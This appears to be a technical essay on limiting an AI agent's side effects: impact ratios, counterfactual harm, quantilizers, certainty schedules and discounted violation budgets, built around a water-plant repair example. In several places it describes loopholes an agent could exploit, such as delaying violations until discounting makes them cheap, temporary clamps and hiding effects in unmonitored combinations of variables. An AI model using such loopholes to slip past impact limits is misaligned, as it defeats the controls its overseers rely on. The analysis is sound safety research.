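A *barrier certificate* applies the stock-price argument to the physical system when harm is possible but unlikely. The designer looks for a function $B$ of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state and never increases on average. The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most $B(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. If the designer finds one with $B(x_0) = 0.05$, the operators have their 95% guarantee with no end date, and they don't need to simulate the future.

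Persistent noise often rules this out, because it keeps pushing $B$ up. If $B$ can rise by up to $c$ per step on average, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le B(x_0) + cT.$$

For the tank, the designer can set $B$ to 0 while the water is clean and 1 once it is contaminated. Under the baseline, $c$ is 0.001, so the bound for 30 days is 0.03, close to the true probability of 0.0296. At 1,000 days the bound reaches 1 and is useless. No other choice of $B$ would give a permanent guarantee, because the tank is certain to become contaminated eventually.

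The operators can have a permanent guarantee if they change what they ask for. The agent is responsible only for the extra hazard of 0.001 per day. If someone fits a full-strength seal 30 days after the repair, this extra hazard stops and totals 0.03 instead of growing without limit. The increase in the chance of contamination peaks at 0.029 on day 30 and then shrinks, so it stays below a limit of 0.05 on every future date. The expected number of clean days lost falls from 500 to about 29. From day 30 on, the chance that the tank is still clean stays at 97% of its baseline value, even as both chances tend to zero. A replacement as late as day 54 would still keep the increase below 0.05. The agent must be right that the new seal is as strong as the old one was and that someone will fit it, but it doesn't have to know what will happen to the tank in ten years.

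## Limiting the ratio between outcomes with and without the agent

In 2018, Turner was trying to work out which effects an agent is responsible for, and assumed for simplicity that the agent could foresee everything. He suggested in passing how one might drop that assumption, which was to compare how likely a side effect is if the agent acts with how likely it is if the agent does nothing. Written as a quotient, this comparison is the *impact ratio*. For an outcome $E$,

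$$\rho(E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{agent acts})}{P(E \mid \text{baseline})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the agent makes no difference to the chance of $E$. To turn the ratio into a limit, the designer picks a number $r$ above 1 and requires

$$\frac{1}{r} \le \rho(E) \le r$$

for every outcome on some list. With $r = 2$, the agent may not more than double the chance of anything on the list, or more than halve it. The lower side protects good outcomes that the agent could make less likely, such as a tank that is still clean next year.

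### Rare outcomes and likely ones

Suppose the agent's repair also raises the chance of a chlorine leak at the plant from one in a million to one in a thousand. The difference is only about 0.001, so a limit of 0.05 on the difference would allow the repair. But the leak becomes 1,000 times as likely, so a limit on the ratio would forbid it.

The ratio also helps with a question Daniel Filan raised on his podcast, AXRP, about how a measure could distinguish an agent that merely changes next year's weather from one that deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city. In the earlier example of 100 coastal towns, an agent that unpredictably changes which town is hit has a ratio of 1 for every town. If the agent steers the storm with certainty, both the difference and the ratio will show it. But an agent that only raises one city's chance of being hit from 0.01 to 0.04 stays within a limit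 of 0.05 on the difference, even though its ratio is 4.

An upper limit on the ratio constrains the agent less when an outcome is already likely. An outcome with baseline probability $p$ can't have a ratio above $1/p$, because no probability exceeds 1. If something would almost certainly happen anyway, the agent can't raise its ratio much above 1. This is partly desirable, and Krakovna and colleagues favour inaction baselines for a similar reason. But an upper limit of 2 alone would let the agent make certain any harm that had a 50% chance of happening without it.

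The lower side closes the gap if the list includes the opposite of each outcome. If a harm has baseline probability $p$, the upper side lets the agent raise it to at most $rp$. The lower side, applied to the harm not happening, lets the agent raise it to at most $1-(1-p)/r$. The two caps meet at $p = 1/(r+1)$, where the harm can become most likely relative to the baseline, and the increase there is

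$$\frac{r}{r+1} - \frac{1}{r+1} = \frac{r-1}{r+1}.$$

So a two-sided ratio limit also limits the difference to 1/3 for $r = 2$ and 0.048 for $r = 1.1$. The reverse isn't true, as the chlorine leak shows.

A limit on the ratio requires the agent to estimate very small probabilities well. Few models can distinguish one in a million from one in ten million, yet the ratio between them is 10. Adding a small constant to both probabilities before dividing reduces this problem. With a constant of 0.0001, a rise from one in ten million to one in a million gives a ratio of only 1.01. The ratio for the chlorine leak falls from 1,000 to about 11, which still breaks a limit of 2. To choose the constant, the designer has to judge how rare an outcome must be before they stop caring about it. That depends on the stakes, and a designer who worries about catastrophes would need a very small constant.

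### The tank with one side and with two

At the water plant, the ratio for contamination by day $T$ is

$$\frac{1 - 0.998^T}{1 - 0.999^T} \approx \frac{1-s^2}{1-s} = 1 + s,$$

where $s = 0.999^T$ is again the chance that the tank is still clean under the baseline. The ratio for staying clean is about $s^2/s = s$.

| End of window | Ratio for contamination | Ratio for staying clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
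| 30 days | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 year | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| 693 days | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 1.03 | 0.026 |

An upper limit on the ratio for contamination gets easier to meet as the window grows. With a limit of 1.5, the faster repair exceeds the limit over a month or a year but meets it over ten years. The limit on the difference had a similar fault.

When the limit applies to the chances of both contamination and a clean tank, a long window no longer helps. Under $r = 2$, the faster repair passes for windows of up to 692 days and fails for longer ones, because the chance of a clean tank is then less than half its baseline value. Under $r = 1.5$, it fails for every window, because the ratio for contamination is too high for nearly two years and the ratio for staying clean is too low from day 405 onward.

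It is less clear whether the verdict at ten years is reasonable. By then the tank has a 2.6% chance of being clean under the baseline and a 0.07% chance after the faster repair. The ratio of 0.026 looks dramatic, but the operators are losing a small chance that they were probably not relying on. The small constant helps here too if the designer makes it large enough. If someone fits a new seal after 30 days, the ratio for staying clean remains at 0.97 and the ratio for contamination falls from 1.97 towards 1, so the repair satisfies $r = 2$ on every future date.

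### Equal ratios and unequal harm

Two actions can have the same impact ratio but hurt different numbers of people. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 20% of patients die, so the ratio for death is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. But only treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

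To separate the two, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same patient under a default action, here no treatment. If $U$ is the patient's utility, the *counterfactual harm* is the expected value of

$$\max\left(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\right),$$

and the benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Treatment 2 kills 20% of the half who would have recovered, so its harm is 0.1 and its benefit is 0.4. Treatment 1 has no harm and a benefit of 0.3. The net gain is 0.3 for both, which is why an agent that looks only at survival rates is indifferent between them.

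Outcome statistics alone don't determine the harm, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated, so the agent also needs a causal model. At the plant, suppose every event that would contaminate the tank after the staff's repair would also contaminate it after the agent's faster one. The harm within a year is then 0.21, the difference between the two probabilities of contamination. If the two repairs exposed the tank to unrelated risks, the harm would be 0.36, because more of the tanks contaminated after the agent's repair would have stayed clean after the staff's.

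### Harm relative to benefit

Someone who asks for a limit on the impact ratio may mean a different ratio, the size of the side effects divided by the size of the intended effect. Richens and colleagues build this ratio into the agent's objective with a harm-aversion parameter $\lambda$. The agent maximises expected utility minus $\lambda$ times expected harm, so it accepts one unit of harm only for at least $1+\lambda$ units of benefit. It prefers treatment 2 to no treatment if $0.4 > (1+\lambda) \times 0.1$, which holds for any $\lambda$ below 3. For any $\lambda$ above zero, it prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2.

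This ratio suits a choice between plans that all do some harm, when harm and benefit are measured in the same unit, as they are for patients. A surgeon can't operate without cutting, so it makes sense to ask whether the cut is in proportion to the cure. But the ratio doesn't limit the total amount of harm. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests \$80 and expects a return with a mean of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant may multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment. A sufficiently harm-averse agent makes the clever trade, but an agent that penalises variance never does, because the trade doesn't reduce the existing variance. The variance-penalising agent may even cancel the investment.

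Multiplying the investment by $K$ causes an expected harm of about $8.3(K-1)$ dollars and an expected benefit of about $108(K-1)$ dollars. The ratio of expected harm to expected benefit is therefore 1 to 13 for any $K$, so a rule based on this ratio either accepts the gamble at every scale or rejects it at every scale. If the agent's aversion $\lambda$ is below about 12, it multiplies the investment by the maximum of 20, and a loss of \$100 that Alice would have suffered anyway becomes a loss of \$2,000.

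The impact ratio is the better choice when the aim is to keep the agent's influence small, or when harm and benefit have no common unit. Even the relative quotient needs a measurement window. Suppose the faster repair restores the flow ten days sooner, and the operators value a day of flow as much as a day with a clean tank. Over the first month, the agent gains ten days of flow and loses half a day with a clean tank, but over ten years the loss grows to 474 days while the gain stays at ten.

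### Counterfactual constraints

Both of these ideas compare the agent with a default and ignore harm that would have happened anyway. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where a common way to train an agent under a safety constraint is to penalise violations and keep raising the penalty until they stop. If some violations are unavoidable, the penalty rises forever and training becomes unstable. At the plant, an operator who demanded a hazard rate below 0.0005 per day would have this problem, because the rate is 0.001 even if the agent does nothing.

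*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) replaces the fixed constraint with a comparison to a default policy that tries to be safe, such as braking. The default policy always satisfies the new constraint, so the problem has a solution from any starting state, even one where a crash is inevitable.

They consider three ways to make the comparison. The weakest requires that the agent, averaged over all starting states, violate the constraint no more than the default does. An agent can meet this requirement while driving recklessly in some places and very carefully in others. A stricter version makes the comparison at every state the agent visits, but still averages over chance. An agent could crash on the icy stretches where the default would have been fine and make up for it on the dry ones.

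The strictest version adapts the harm measure of Richens and colleagues. After each step, the training program replays the situation with the default policy in control and the same random factors, such as road friction. The agent is penalized for any violation beyond what the default policy caused in the replay, and gets no credit when it does better than the default.

Vaskov and colleagues tested counterfactual constraints on a simulated rover with uncertain friction and on parking a tractor with a trailer, and report that they produced safer policies than existing constrained methods. The replays worked because the researchers had the simulator and could see every random draw. A repair agent at a real plant sees only one history and has to infer the random events from it. The researchers also designed the default policies by hand, and a poor default makes the constraint lenient, so an agent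 compared with careless staff may be equally careless.

### Worlds that barely overlap

Limiting the ratio does not work for complete descriptions of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that each description has probability zero either with the agent or without it, so the ratio is zero or infinite. No value of $r$ is a workable limit, even if the agent does nothing after someone switches it on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is infinite for the same reason.

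They address this with *coarse graining*, which treats all worlds with the same values of the chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, as one cell. A cell can then contain worlds with the agent and worlds without it, so both probabilities can be above zero. The designer has to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the agent is present. The agent's own electricity consumption would reveal this, but the whole county's consumption is acceptable if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

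Merging worlds into cells can only bring ratios closer to 1, because a merged cell's ratio is the average of the ratios inside it, weighted by their baseline probabilities. This averaging removes the infinities, but it can also hide harm. For example, a cell that includes both clean and contaminated tanks has a ratio of 1 after any repair. The choice of cells therefore depends on the designer's values, and Krakovna's doubt that a useful measure can be neutral about values applies to that choice.

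Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that a powerful agent can't gain control without disturbing some of them. The number of cells would then exceed the number of particles in the reachable universe. With so many cells, a measure based on differences can miss large effects. Suppose there are just 30 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each with even odds under the baseline, and the agent forces ten of them to "yes". Under the baseline, every cell had a probability of about one in a billion. With the agent, some have a probability of about one in a million and the rest have zero. The largest difference for any single cell, which is Armstrong and Levinstein's $R$, is below one in a million, although the agent has fixed a third of the facts.

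The ratio is 1,024 for the cells that remain possible and zero for the others, so the limit would forbid the agent's action. But the limit can also be too strict. If the agent had instead nudged 1,000 unrelated variables by a ratio of 1.01 each, some cell would have a ratio of about 21,000, and the limit would forbid what may be a harmless background effect. A designer would probably do better to apply the ratio to each variable separately and to a few chosen combinations, such as the total number of poisonings in a city, but the agent could then hide an effect in a combination that nobody chose.

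### Making room for the task

A two-sided limit also forbids the agent's task if the task's intended outcome is on the list. Suppose the staff had a 2% chance of getting the pump running tonight and the agent has a 96% chance. The ratio is 48, and the operators called the agent because they wanted that increase.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing only worlds in which the task succeeded. In their example, an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and in the baseline a random process picks one. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, somebody announces that the advice was good. The limit applies only to worlds with the announcement, and compares those where the AI picked the stock with those where the random process did. The AI may make the announcement up to a thousand times as likely, but given the announcement, everything else has to look much as it would after a lucky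 random pick.

For the pump, the baseline would be the 2% of worlds in which the staff finish tonight. Those worlds are unusual in other ways. If staff who hurry weaken the seal half the time, the average hazard rate just after such a repair is 0.0015, and the ratio for the agent's repair falls from 2 to 1.33 even though the agent is no safer. The method works best when success in the baseline depends on luck unrelated to the side effects, as with a random stock.

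### Small ratios multiply

Suppose the designer checks the agent one step at a time and allows a ratio of at most 1.01 at each step. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so the ratios multiply too. After 1,000 steps, the ratio for some history can be as high as

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

A total limit of 2 is used up after 69 such steps. To stay within 2 over 1,000 steps, each step would need a ratio of at most about 1.0007. The stepwise baseline misses this accumulation because it takes the results of earlier steps as given, while a baseline set at the start of the task measures the total. Ratios also multiply across agents. Armstrong and Levinstein list as an unsolved issue that a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a low impact alone. They propose making each AI indifferent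 to what the others do, but call this a patch.

*Differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data, uses the same inequality. A method of publishing is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, in either direction. This is the two-sided impact limit with $r = e^{\varepsilon}$ and the person in place of the agent. Over $k$ published results, the factors multiply to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

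Privacy researchers have a better bound for long series. The worst case requires every step to come out the way that the agent made more likely, and that rarely happens, because some steps push the ratio up and others push it down. If one tolerates an exception of total probability $\delta$, the exponent after $k$ steps is only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon\left(e^{\varepsilon}-1\right).$$

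For 1,000 steps with a ratio of 1.01 each and a $\delta$ of one in a million, this comes to about 1.75, so the total ratio is at most 5.8 instead of 21,000. The exception matters more here than in privacy, because the bound does not limit outcomes whose probability rises by less than $\delta$, and a rare catastrophe may be one of them. The designer therefore has to set $\delta$ well below the probability of the worst outcome worth preventing.

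### An infinite history

The second term in that exponent grows in proportion to the number of steps, so even the better bound grows without limit over an infinite history. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani shows that no better calculation can avoid this when the steps are independent.

This applies to a version of the example in which contamination can recur. The staff clean and refill the tank overnight whenever it becomes contaminated, so each day is independent, with a probability of contamination of 0.001 under the baseline and 0.002 after the faster repair. After any finite number of days, every possible record has nonzero probability under both repairs, so all the ratios are finite. But over an infinite record, the share of contaminated days converges to the daily probability. The outcome "the long-run share is above 0.0015" therefore has probability 0 under the baseline and 1 after the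 faster repair, which makes its ratio infinite.

Kakutani's theorem describes when this happens. Ritter (1979), in *On Kakutani's Dichotomy Theorem for Infinite Products of not Necessarily Independent Functions*, states that if no single step can produce a result that was impossible under the baseline, there are only two possibilities for the infinite history. Either no outcome goes from probability zero to a positive probability, or the two distributions are *mutually singular*, meaning that some outcome has probability 1 in one and 0 in the other. LePage and Mandrekar (1972), in *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomies from Zero-One Laws*, derive this from a zero-one law, a theorem that certain events about infinite sequences have probability either 0 or 1.

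To find out which case applies, one calculates for each step $t$ how far the two distributions overlap,

$$A_t = \sum_x \sqrt{P_t(x)\,Q_t(x)},$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If each step has the same possible results in both cases, the histories are mutually singular exactly when the product of all the $A_t$ is zero. At the plant, $A_t$ is about 0.999914 every day. The product is still 0.73 after ten years, but 0.04 after a century, and it tends to zero. Any persistent difference does the same, however small.

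A small difference can take a very long time to produce a large ratio. Armstrong and Levinstein propose measuring how much data about the future an observer needs before the expected ratio between the two cases, or its inverse, exceeds 10. For the doubled hazard rate, that takes about 2,300 daily records, or a little over six years. If the repair raised the rate by only 1%, to 0.00101, it would take about 63,000 years. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all time, but a designer using a century-long window could ignore the 1% increase.

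A difference that fades can pass Kakutani's test and still have no finite ratio. Suppose the seal slowly settles, so that the extra probability of contamination on day $t$ is $0.001/t$. The overlaps then approach 1 fast enough for their product to stay above zero. But the ratio for contamination on every one of the first $T$ days is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{t}\right) = T + 1,$$

which grows without end, even though nobody will ever see such a run of bad luck. If the extra probability falls like $0.001/t^2$, the ratio never exceeds 3.7. So a finite two-sided limit over an infinite history needs a faster decline than Kakutani's condition does, and it is the same kind of decline that a permanent guarantee against contamination needed.

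Real steps depend on one another, so the clean split can fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staff fit a new seal on the first day. Half of the agent's possible histories are then like the baseline, so no outcome has a ratio below 0.5, but the ratio for a long-run share above 0.0015 is still infinite.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is a design that limits a ratio without measuring side effects. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem using the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A maximising agent picks the plan with the highest score, which may be a very strange plan.

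A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as what a competent engineer might do. It ranks the actions by how well they do the task, keeps the best fraction $q$ by base probability, and picks from these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any cost $C$ that is never negative, it follows that

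$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[C].$$

The designer doesn't need to know what $C$ is. If one in 10,000 of the engineers' repairs would ruin the tank, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ ruins it at most once in 1,000 repairs, whereas a maximiser might choose the ruinous repair every time. Drawing $N$ repairs from the base distribution and carrying out the best one gives a similar guarantee, with $N$ in place of $1/q$.

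The base distribution has to include useful actions. If it always does nothing, every other action has probability zero, and multiplying by $1/q$ still gives zero, so the quantilizer also does nothing. The base distribution is therefore a different baseline from inaction, and it includes any harm that engineers commonly cause.

The limit also applies only to increases in probability. Actions outside the best fraction get probability zero, so a quantilizer may never do something that the engineers usually do. If 90% of them check the seal after a repair but the check slows the work down, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may never check it. The probability of skipping the check then rises from 0.1 to 1, which the limit of 10 allows.

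The factors for each step multiply here too, so a quantilizer that picks each of ten steps with $q = 0.1$ can make a sequence of steps ten billion times as likely as it would be if the engineers were acting. To keep the total factor at 10 over 1,000 steps, $q$ must be about 0.998 at each step, and the agent then does little more than imitate the engineers. Choosing among whole plans keeps the factor at $1/q$, but requires the agent to sample or rank complete plans in advance.

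Vanessa Kosoy's version works for sequences of actions without either cost. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with known states, actions and transition probabilities. In place of histories, it uses $Z_\pi(s)$, the discounted share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. An imaginary adversary chooses a penalty for each state, subject to an average penalty of at most 1 under the reference policy $\sigma$. The worst choice is to put the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to $\sigma$. The agent therefore maximises

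$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the ratio matters. The best policy may have to act at random, unlike in ordinary planning. Finding it is not much harder, though, and Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an algorithm can compute it exactly in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

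The ratio compares the average time spent in each state, so it doesn't multiply with each step. If the staff refill the tank after each contamination, the faster repair doubles the time spent contaminated, and the ratio stays at 2 over any horizon, while the ratios for whole histories become infinite. However, comparing average times misses any harm that depends on the order of events. If two contaminations in a row are worse than two a year apart, the state description has to include when the last one happened.

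In the original example, where the tank stays contaminated, the ratio for time spent contaminated is 1.83 at a daily discount factor of 0.99. It falls towards 1 as the discount factor rises, since the tank spends most of a long future contaminated anyway. Kosoy's formula limits the ratio only from above, so it would barely restrict the faster repair at high enough discount factors. But the ratio for time spent clean falls only from 0.92 to 0.52 as the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, and never goes below 0.5, because the tank stays clean for 500 days on average instead of 1,000. If a designer also limited the ratio from below, with $r = 2$, the faster repair would just meet that limit at every discount factor.

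## Letting the required certainty fall with time

A limit on the impact ratio is easy to check if the agent knows both hazard rates. At the water plant the rates are 0.002 and 0.001, so the ratio is 2 on every day after the faster repair, and the repair just meets a limit of $r = 2$. A real agent would be less sure of the ratio, and usually less sure of its value next year than tomorrow. If the designer requires 95% certainty for every future date, an agent whose certainty keeps falling for later dates will not meet the requirement for dates far enough ahead.

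The designer could loosen $r$ for later dates, but that would permit larger effects. The alternative is to keep $r$ fixed and lower the certainty instead:

$$P\left(\frac{1}{r} \le \rho_t \le r\right) \ge c(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the impact ratio on day $t$, the left side is the available certainty, and $c(t)$ is a *certainty schedule*, a rule that sets the required certainty for each future date. If $c(t)$ falls with time, the agent must be nearly sure that it won't more than double tomorrow's hazard rate, but it may act with some doubt about the rate in five years. This formulation is apparently original, although its parts appear in forum discussions of impact limits and in control theory.

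### A probability about a probability

The ratio of the two probabilities is itself uncertain, because the chance of contamination depends on facts the agent may not know, such as the condition of the seal. The agent can calculate the ratio for each possible condition. The available certainty is the total probability of the conditions under which the ratio stays within the limit.

Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to the seal behaving as planned, with a ratio of 2, and 10% to the seal being cracked, with a hazard rate of 0.02 and a ratio of 20. The available certainty is then 0.9, so the schedule allows the repair wherever $c(t)$ is 0.9 or less. It would allow the repair even if the cracked seal had a ratio of 200, because the rule depends only on whether the limit is broken, not by how much. If the agent averaged the two hazard rates before checking the limit, it would get a rate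 of 0.0038 and a ratio of 3.8, which breaks the limit.

The designer has to decide which facts count as unknown conditions and which as chance. If the agent's list of conditions included everything that determines when contamination happens, each condition would make contamination on a given day either certain or impossible, and the ratios would be as useless as they are for complete descriptions of the world. The state of the seal probably belongs on the list, but the path of each microbe doesn't.

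One advantage of the rule is that it blocks actions whose effects the agent can't predict. A commenter on the forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* objects that a penalty on side effects would miss butterfly effects that are difficult to model, so the agent would have an incentive to channel its impact through them. A certainty rule blocks such actions because an agent that can't tell what an action will do to the ratio has low available certainty, though this protection weakens as $c$ falls. The rule still allows the agent to reshuffle a hurricane at random, because the agent knows that the ratio for each town is 1.

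### How long a schedule lasts

Suppose the agent is sure of the seal's condition on the day of the repair, but other people will work on the tank later. Each day, their work has a 1 in 2,000 chance of damaging the weakened seal and permanently pushing the hazard rate above 0.002. The available certainty on day $t$ is the chance that this hasn't happened yet, which is about $e^{-0.0005t}$.

A fixed requirement of 0.95 holds for about 103 days, since $-\ln 0.95 / 0.0005 \approx 103$. The schedule

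$$c(t) = 0.5 + 0.45\,e^{-t/365}$$

also starts at 0.95 but sinks towards 0.5, and it holds for about 1,340 days. The margin is widest after about 400 days, when the available certainty is 0.82 and the schedule requires 0.65.

Strictly, the rule covers every future date, so both versions forbid the repair on the day the agent proposes it. They allow it only if the measurement window closes before the requirement fails. Lowering the required certainty extends the longest usable window from a little over three months to more than three and a half years, but a window is still needed.

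| Required certainty on day $t$ | After 1 year | After 10 years | How long the repair meets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.95$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 103 days |
| $0.95\,e^{-0.0004t}$ | 0.82 | 0.22 | 513 days |
| $0.5 + 0.45\,e^{-t/365}$ | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1,340 days |
| $0.95/(1+t/365)$ | 0.48 | 0.09 | 15.7 years |
| $0.95\,e^{-0.0005t}$ | 0.79 | 0.15 | For ever |
| Available certainty, for comparison | 0.83 | 0.16 | |

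Any schedule with a floor above zero eventually fails, because the available certainty falls toward zero. A floor of 0.1 fails after 12.6 years and a floor of 0.01 after about 25. A schedule that itself falls toward zero can also fail. The schedule $0.95/(1+t/365)$ is the most lenient in the table at ten years, but it fails before year sixteen because it falls more slowly than an exponential in the long run. Only a schedule that keeps falling at least as fast as the available certainty holds indefinitely.

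Such a schedule eventually requires almost no certainty. By year twenty, $0.95\,e^{-0.0005t}$ is below 0.025, so the agent could be 97% sure of breaking the limit and still comply. Keeping $r$ fixed offers little protection by then.

The difficulty arises when the available certainty tends to zero. If someone fits a full-strength seal on day 30, the ratio returns to 1 whatever happened to the old seal. The available certainty falls to its lowest point, 0.985, on day 30 and then recovers, so even a fixed requirement of 0.95 can be met indefinitely, provided the agent is sure that someone will fit the new seal. A falling schedule is therefore most useful for effects that nobody plans to end.

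### Chance constraints

Engineers call a requirement of this kind a *chance constraint*. It limits the probability of breaking a rule when nobody can guarantee that the rule will hold. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, apply chance constraints to AI systems, for example to a chatbot that should give harmful responses in fewer than 1% of cases. For each constraint $i$, the user sets a threshold, and the system picks the best action for which

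$$P(\text{the action breaks constraint } i) \le \text{threshold}_i.$$

A certainty schedule is a set of chance constraints with thresholds of $1 - c(t)$, each covering a single date. For the damaged seal, covering dates separately makes no difference, because the ratio stays outside the limit once it goes outside. But if the ratio could go outside the limit and return, independently each day, a certainty of 0.95 for every date would still allow about 18 days of violations a year.

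The method also needs a trustworthy estimate of the probability. Kim and colleagues use a second model to classify actions as safe or unsafe, and measure how often it is wrong on labeled examples. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an action is unsafe when the classifier calls it safe. Suppose one repair in ten breaks the limit, and the classifier catches 90% of those while passing 95% of the good ones. About 1.2% of the repairs it passes still break the limit, so the available certainty is 0.988.

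The system also trains on these examples, so its results on them overstate its reliability. Kim and colleagues compensate by allowing for small changes in the classifier's output around each example and using the least favourable result. In their experiments on production planning, reinforcement learning and text generation, the method was up to 140 times safer than earlier ones at similar performance. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples resemble the cases the system will handle.

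The hard part of limiting delayed effects is getting the labels. Someone can label a chatbot's response in a minute, but labeling a repair as safe after ten years means waiting ten years or relying on a model of how seals age. How certain we can be about distant effects will probably always depend more on models than on records.

### A discounted budget for violations

The closest established method to a certainty schedule comes from *model predictive control*. A controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, give such a controller a budget $b$ for violations over an infinite future:

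$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(\text{violation at } t) \le b.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a late violation less weight than an early one. Without it, the sum would be infinite for any system subject to persistent random disturbances of unlimited size, because the chance of a violation would never approach zero.

In the earlier example of a controlled water level, the tank overflows on about one day in 130,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted sum is only about 0.0008, below a budget of 0.1, although the tank is certain to overflow eventually. The constraint covers an infinite future only in the sense that every date has a nonzero weight.

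Yan and colleagues assume that the controller knows only the average and the variance of the disturbances. They therefore replace each probability with a bound from Chebyshev's inequality,

$$P(|x| \ge L) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{L^2},$$

which holds for any distribution but can be very cautious. For the water level it gives about 5% per day instead of one in 130,000, so the discounted sum comes to about 5 and breaks the budget. In their simulated example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 3.5, the actual discounted sum was about 0.83, and they attribute the gap to this inequality. In a later version of the method, Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2020), in *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, reduce the excess caution by letting the controller adjust how strongly it reacts to deviations while it runs.

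A budget of 3.5 is loose enough to allow a system to fail permanently after ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sum is at most 10, which it reaches if the system is certain to violate the limit at every step. If violations are certain only from the tenth step onwards, the sum is 3.49, which is within the budget. The simulated controller had no reason to behave like that because it was also keeping the system close to a target, but an agent whose task rewards it for a late violation would have a reason.

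### Waiting until violations are cheap

With a budget of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-day violation that is certain to happen on day $t$ counts as $0.99^t$ against the budget. This is 0.1 or less from day 230, so from then on the agent may break the limit for a day with certainty and still satisfy the constraint. A certain violation that starts on day $t$ and never ends counts as $0.99^t/(1-0.99)$, which is within the budget from day 688.

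The constraint also implies a certainty schedule. Since one date can use at most the whole budget, the certainty on day $t$ must be at least

$$1 - \frac{b}{\gamma^t}.$$

This starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.73 on day 100 and 0.25 on day 200. It reaches zero by day 230.

Raising $\gamma$ postpones the loophole but creates another problem. The last column of this table gives the discounted sum for the faster repair, whose violation probability on day $t$ is $1 - e^{-0.0005t}$.

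| Discount per day | One certain violation passes from | A permanent violation passes from | Sum for the faster repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Day 22 | Day 44 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | Day 230 | Day 688 | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | Day 2,302 | Day 9,206 | 333 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the constraint forbids the faster repair, whose certainty fades slowly, because it exceeds the budget by a factor of 47. Yet the constraint allows a plan that is sure to wreck the seal in year two. The repair fits the budget only if the discount factor is about 0.93 or lower, and at 0.93 the constraint allows a violation that is sure to happen, as long as it happens on day 32 or later.

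Dividing by the total weight, so that the budget limits an average, doesn't help. With a budget of 0.1, this allows the faster repair, whose average at 0.99 is 0.047. But it also allows a single certain violation, even on the first day, because that adds at most 0.01 to the average, and it allows a permanent violation that starts on day 230 or later.

An agent could exploit the temporary-clamp loophole described in the discussion of impact shunting. The even faster repair has a hazard rate of 0.004, a ratio of 4, so it breaks the limit of 2 from the start. If the agent adds a clamp that holds the rate at its baseline for two years and then falls off, the discounted sum stays within the budget. The agent doesn't have to conceal when the clamp will fail.

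### What would stop a delayed violation

A designer could add a hard cap on the ratio that applies regardless of the schedule. For example, the ratio might have to stay within 2 with certainty $c(t)$ and within 5 in every case the agent considers possible. This works if the worst case is bounded. If damage to the weakened seal can never raise the hazard rate above 0.004, the ratio never exceeds 4 and a cap of 5 always holds. Without such a bound, the cap amounts to a required certainty of 1, and the repair fails on the first day.

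The schedule doesn't account for how far the agent exceeds the limit. The cap makes up for this, but it has no effect on timing. The repair with the clamp ends at a ratio of 4, which the cap allows. A cap of 3 would block that repair, but it would also block the ordinary faster repair, because damage might raise its ratio to 4 too.

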